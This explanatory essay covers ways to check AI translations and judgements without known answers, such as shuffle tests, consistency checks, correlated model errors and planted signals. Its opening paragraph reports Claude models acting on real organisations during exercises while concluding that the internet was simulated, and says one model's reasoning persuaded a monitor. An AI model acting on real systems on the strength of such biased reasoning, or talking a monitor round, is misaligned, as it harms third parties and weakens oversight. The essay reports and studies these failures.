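Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was told it had no internet access but, because of a configuration mistake, did. Its actions affected real organisations. The testers didn't know about the access either, and Anthropic discovered the first incidents in a later review of environments that should have been sealed off (Fortune, 2026). One research model spent considerable time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica, although most of the evidence pointed the other way. It eventually recognised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret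 it as real. In July Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have acted on a sincere mistake. It now attributes their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. When Anthropic later tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too that the surroundings were simulated.

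## Tests that need no known answer

Biologists can't ask a whale what it meant, but they can check whether a translation has the properties a correct one should have, such as making sense. Goldwasser and colleagues worked out when plausibility alone would be enough to find the right translation.

### Translating without a dictionary

Software can translate between some languages, such as English and French, without having seen any translated examples. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. A reader who knows no Welsh could guess what the words mean from English sentences saying that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat small crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as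 "sharks" does in the English, so it should be "shark". That makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

For languages of this kind, they prove that the error is at most a constant times

log n / (g²d) + (1/g) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of animals that English names, r is the number that the other language names, d is the average number of facts about each animal, g is how far the two languages agree on those facts, and m is the number of sentences available. More sentences shrink the square-root term but not the other term, because two animals that eat the same things and have the same predators remain interchangeable. This other term is smaller when d is large, so a language that expresses more facts is easier to translate.

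Whales don't talk about smartphones, so we can't expect translations of their conversations to resemble ordinary English text. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a language model can estimate how plausible any English text is as something a whale might have said. The method picks the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall. It can succeed because wrong translators sometimes produce nonsense, such as "I died three times tomorrow."

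Suppose a bad translator gets 20% of exchanges wrong and 10% of its wrong translations are nonsense. Then 2% of its translations are nonsense, and the chance that it produces none in 2,000 exchanges is 0.98²⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁸. Giving each of 22 coda types one of six meanings yields about 10¹⁷ possible translators. Even if nearly all of them were this bad, on average fewer than one of the bad ones would translate all 2,000 exchanges without producing nonsense.

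The general theorem has the same form. The error is at most about ln N / (s × m), apart from a constant. Here N is the number of possible translators, s is the share of texts that are nonsense, and m is the number of recorded texts or the number of different texts in the language, whichever is smaller. If whales had only 22 different messages, recording more than 22 would not lower this limit on the error.

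The theorem assumes that nonsense is scattered at random, so every mistranslation is equally likely to be detected. Real mistakes are not all equally likely to be detected. A translator that always rendered "aunt" as "mother" might produce sensible English for years. The theorem also assumes that the right translator is among the candidates and that the language model doesn't rule out what whales really say. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their results only on artificial languages they generated to fit these assumptions.

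### The shuffle test

Plausible English is weak evidence of a correct translation when the translator can write freely. Paradise and colleagues had several models translate a Santali Wikipedia article about a disused railway line in Patna. Santali is an Indian language with little text online. Given the whole article at once, GPT-3.5 wrote about people's bond with wild animals, GPT-4 wrote about the Sarna religion, and GPT-5 wrote about the railway.

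A common way to evaluate translations without a reference is to have a language model rate the English translation. With this method, more than 94% of the whole-article translations by both GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored at least 90 out of 100. Many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations scored zero when compared with the English version of the article.

The shuffle test makes this kind of invention harder. Software translates each turn of a conversation separately, without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled:

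score = share of comparisons in which the original order makes more sense

Guessing scores 0.5, and a translator that invents each turn separately should score about the same, because nothing makes its turns fit together. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article paragraph by paragraph, it produced passages about forest fires, a revolt against the British, a thirsty crow and a man who meets a tiger.

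To test whether the score tracks quality, Paradise and colleagues had fifteen OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text. They used GPT-5 as the judge because it could identify the original order of untranslated English paragraphs 96% of the time. It compared each translation with ten shuffled versions, judging each pair twice with the positions swapped. Separately, GPT-4 scored the translations against the English articles.

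They repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 invented for alien species. The speakers of one are swarms of up to 64 stones that share one mind, and the speakers of another communicate using neutrinos. The table gives the correlation between the shuffle score and the score that used reference translations.

| What the researchers compared | Human languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
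| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual translations from the human languages, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. Even the ranking was fairly easy, since the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and almost any measure that improves with each generation would have put them in roughly the right order.

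The invented languages are less like whale communication than they seem, because the translators received tens of thousands of characters explaining each language and its speakers' culture. Nobody can write such a guide for whale codas.

### Inventing coherence

A fluent model could easily pass the shuffle test if it saw the whole conversation, because it could make up a sensible conversation of its own. Translating the turns separately prevents this unless something in each turn reveals its position. Paradise and colleagues give the example of segments that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers correctly. They expect that anyone reading the output would notice.

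Other clues would be harder to notice. Suppose a group of whales swims away from the microphone, so its codas get fainter. A translator could turn loud codas into greetings, quieter ones into remarks about food and the faintest into farewells. The translations would make the most sense in their original order, so the score would be high even though every translation was wrong. Biologists could equalise the volume and run the test again, but they would have to think of each such clue. If developers trained a translator to do well on the test, the training would reward it for using clues they had missed.

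A high score is therefore evidence that the English depends on something that changes during the conversation, but not that the English has the right subject. A translator that consistently replaced talk about squid with talk about fish would score just as well.

A low score is also ambiguous, because even a perfect translation can get one. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" An accurate translation of that conversation would make as much sense shuffled as in its original order.

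### Listening or playing sounds back

Paradise and colleagues hope that tests like this will reduce the need for playback experiments, which can disturb animals. They compare learning from recordings with an idealised form of playback in which each experiment could reveal one bit of information about the right translator. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback, a quarter of the playback budget buys enough recordings to learn a translator at most about 5 percentage points worse than one learned from playback.

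"Worse" here is defined by a score that researchers can compute, such as the shuffle test. If a translator can score well by tracking volume, more recordings will make it better at tracking volume. The calculation shows that listening can be an efficient way to optimise a score, but this helps only if the score measures translation.

The Israeli neuroscientists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi accept in their commentary, *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, that AI can generate new animal sounds, but they argue that determining the context of those sounds is very difficult. They want controlled experiments that measure how animals respond, according to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*.

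Researchers have not settled what would count as decoding another species' communication. Keen (2024), in *Field Notes*, describes a workshop in New Mexico where 50 researchers, writers and artists drafted criteria for this. They still disagreed about basic questions, such as whether anyone can decode animals' signals without understanding their social lives. But they agreed that decoding should focus on how animals communicate with each other in nature, with as little interference as possible.

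### What a contradiction proves

Consistency checks need fewer assumptions than the shuffle test. Suppose two microphones record the same whale exchanges, and a translator gives conflicting translations for 30% of them. At least one translation in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 15% of all translations are wrong. This follows without any knowledge of whales, as long as each exchange has only one meaning.

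A consistency check can show that a set of outputs contains errors, but not that it is free of them. Even if there were no conflicts, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, a translator that answered "hello" to every coda would produce no conflicts.

The check also doesn't reveal which output is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates the accuracy of classifiers by combining many contradictions between their logically connected answers. For example, if nothing can be both a city and an animal, a classifier that calls something a city and another that calls it an animal can't both be right. On four real datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy without using any correct answers. But the method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree.

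### Calculating accuracy from agreement

Under certain conditions, the accuracy of three judges who answer the same yes-or-no questions can be calculated from how often they agree. Let c₁₂ be the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree. When yes and no are equally common, c₁₂ is the correlation between their answers.

Suppose also that the judges' errors are conditionally independent and symmetric, meaning that each judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no. If p₁ and p₂ are the judges' accuracies, then

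c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs follow the same rule. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything that depends on judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Three judges who are each 80% accurate agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so each pair agrees 68% of the time. Then c is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and the formula correctly gives 80%. If the judges are only 60% accurate but share many of their errors, the same calculation can go badly wrong:

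| Judges' real accuracy | Errors | Each pair agrees | c | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 60% | Shared | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |

The formula therefore ranks the worse judges above the better ones. It also can't distinguish judges who are right 80% of the time from judges who are wrong 80% of the time, so anyone using it has to assume the judges do better than chance.

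Three judges can't be tested for shared errors, because their three agreement rates are just enough to calculate their three accuracies. A fourth judge makes a partial test possible: if the errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄ should equal c₁₃ × c₂₄. The test can catch two judges who copy each other, but it misses an error that all four share equally.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that the assumption of independence may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated or for programs with different designs or sources of information. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger proved that, under this assumption, such accuracy estimates approach the true values as the number of questions grows. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out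 that the judges' accuracies don't determine how correlated their errors are.

### How often models share errors

Language models clearly violate the assumption that judges err independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two large collections. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time in the other (13% by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak judges with stronger ones may therefore make the judges less independent.

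Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information is roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

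The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Some sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

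If three judges were each 68% accurate on yes-or-no questions and their errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, each pair would agree about 73% of the time. The agreement formula would then estimate their accuracy at 84%.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, or about 5%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Voting could not have found the right answers to those 17 problems, because no model gave them.

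Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation in forecasting. Three older models answered 568 questions about future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. By that method, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had any opinion about the questions.

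Models sometimes agree for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more than they would by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. A biologist who gave several models a meaningless coda might likewise get similar translations.

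### When agreement helps

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of different models chose the correct answer more often than repeated attempts by a single model, by up to 20 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition. It attributes this to different models tending to give different wrong answers, so that the right answer gets the most votes.

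Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results partly support this. On AIME problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 20% to 63% of its wrong answers, depending on the model. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the range was 65% to 87%. In their tests on facts, common sense and forecasting, no voting method consistently improved on a single answer, even with 125 votes per question.

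Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model judged answers correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Votes from a mix of model families weren't independent either.

Models that share assumptions about whales may agree on a wrong English translation, even though a translation can be wrong in countless ways. Hsu's procedure for his physics paper, in which models checked each step until they agreed, has the same weakness.

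### Twelve models with similar ideas

Different models also propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four companies and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

| | Materials science | Biology |
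|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hypotheses from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of hypotheses from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last two rows are estimates that count near-duplicates as less than one idea each. A scientist who consulted ten models instead of one would gain less than one extra idea.

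Some similarity is inevitable because all the models were extending the same paper. The figures don't show whether ten scientists would have differed more, and several models may favour the same hypothesis because it is a good one. But a researcher shouldn't count ten models' support for a hypothesis as ten separate reasons to believe it.

### Rewarding informative answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict what others will say. If several people witnessed a car crash, an honest description from one should help an investigator predict the others' descriptions, while a random invention should not. The investigator doesn't need to know what happened. But if the witnesses have agreed on a false story, one witness's account will also help predict the others'.

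The method can work with language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used a small model to help score answers from three larger models of different sizes in 85 subject areas. The larger models tended to score higher, and scores were positively correlated with accuracy across subjects. A weak model may therefore be able to help rank more capable models.

A related method asks respondents to predict how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% of people think it is while 40% know that it isn't. If those who know also expect most people to get it wrong, the average prediction might be that only 18% will say no. Because 40% say no, the method chooses that answer, although it is the minority view.

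This method depends on a minority that knows the truth and expects others to miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among models. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. This result has limited generality because the exam was made up of questions that models had missed, so popular answers are likely to be wrong. On the other tests, choosing the opposite did no better than chance. Whale translation also has no informed minority.

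### Planted signals

Researchers can create some ground truth by secretly planting a signal. In September 2010 a small team moved the mirrors of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors to imitate a wave from two merging stars or black holes. Their colleagues knew that the team might do this, but not when. They found the signal, calculated that random noise would produce one like it less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing a discovery. The team revealed in March 2011 that it had planted the signal.

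The exercise tested the software and the scientists' judgement together, before anyone had a confirmed gravitational wave to test them on. It showed that they could find the kind of signal the team had planted. Collins's objection to Weber's critics still applies, because someone who doubts that real waves resemble the planted signal can doubt the test.

Editors can use the same idea to estimate how many errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose they plant 50 errors in an AI-written report, and a reviewer finds 40 of them along with 20 errors that were already there. If real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 80% of the real errors, so there were about 25 and about 5 remain. If real errors are half as likely to be found, there were about 50 and about 30 remain. Planted errors also supply labelled examples of mistakes. According to a theorem by Karbasi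 and colleagues, detecting hallucinations is generally impossible without such examples.

Biologists could mix meaningless codas generated by the WhAM model into their recordings of whales. If a translator turned the fake codas into conversations as sensible as its translations of real ones, its English would probably be invented. If its translations of the fake codas made less sense, the biologists would learn less, because WhAM's codas have odd volumes and rhythms that the translator might detect without being able to translate real codas.

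Data a model hasn't seen can serve a similar purpose. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, used a type of network that had already found known structure in recordings of human speech. They trained it on five types of coda, none with more than five clicks. When they pushed its internal settings beyond the range used in training, it produced longer codas with more regular and closely spaced clicks, as in real long codas. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about how codas are built, though not about what they mean.

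### Predictions registered in advance

A prediction is most convincing when someone records it before the data exist. Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a public database before they run a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Human researchers often find registration a burden, but an AI system could do it automatically. The database would also preserve failures, which scientists seldom publish.

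A translation can contain a prediction too. Paradise and colleagues imagine a young whale asking its mother to dive and the mother answering, "Ten more breaths, and we will." If a translator produced that sentence while the whales were still at the surface, biologists could register the prediction and count the breaths before the whales dived.

Suppose whales dive in 25% of five-minute periods. A translator predicts 20 times that they will dive in the next five minutes and is right 15 times. If its translations had nothing to do with diving, it would do this well only about 4 times in a million. Registration matters because developers who secretly tried a million useless translators could expect about four to pass, and might publish only those.

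Even an honest success would leave some doubt about whether the English translation is accurate. Whales might click faster before a dive, and a translator could turn fast clicking into "let's go for a dive" without knowing what the clicks mean. More specific predictions are better evidence, since faster clicking alone would be unlikely to reveal that the whales will dive after exactly ten breaths. Biologists also need translations that make predictions, because a remark about how the water felt yesterday would be hard to test by later observation.

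### What each test can rule out

The table ranks the methods by how many explanations other than the truth a good result can rule out, starting with the strongest.

| Method | A good result makes this unlikely | It can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Registered predictions | Lucky guesses and successes selected afterwards | A correct prediction with a wrong explanation |
| Planted signals | Failure to detect errors or signals like the planted ones | Failure on different kinds |
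| Shuffle test | Translations invented separately for each turn | Hidden clues to the order and consistent mistranslation |
| Consistency checks | Outputs that contradict each other | Any consistent falsehood |
| Agreement and peer prediction | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models share |

Registered predictions rank first because a new observation can contradict all the models at once, and agreement between models ranks last because models often share their mistakes. The order would be different if the tests were ranked by how much a bad result proves. A contradiction proves that at least one output is wrong, but a failed prediction may be due to a faulty instrument, and a low shuffle score to a repetitive conversation.

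The weaker tests are also the quickest. Developers can get translations from several models in minutes, but testing predictions about dives could take months at sea. It makes sense to run the quick tests first, because developers can reject a translator without a sea trial if it gives contradictory translations of two recordings of the same exchange.
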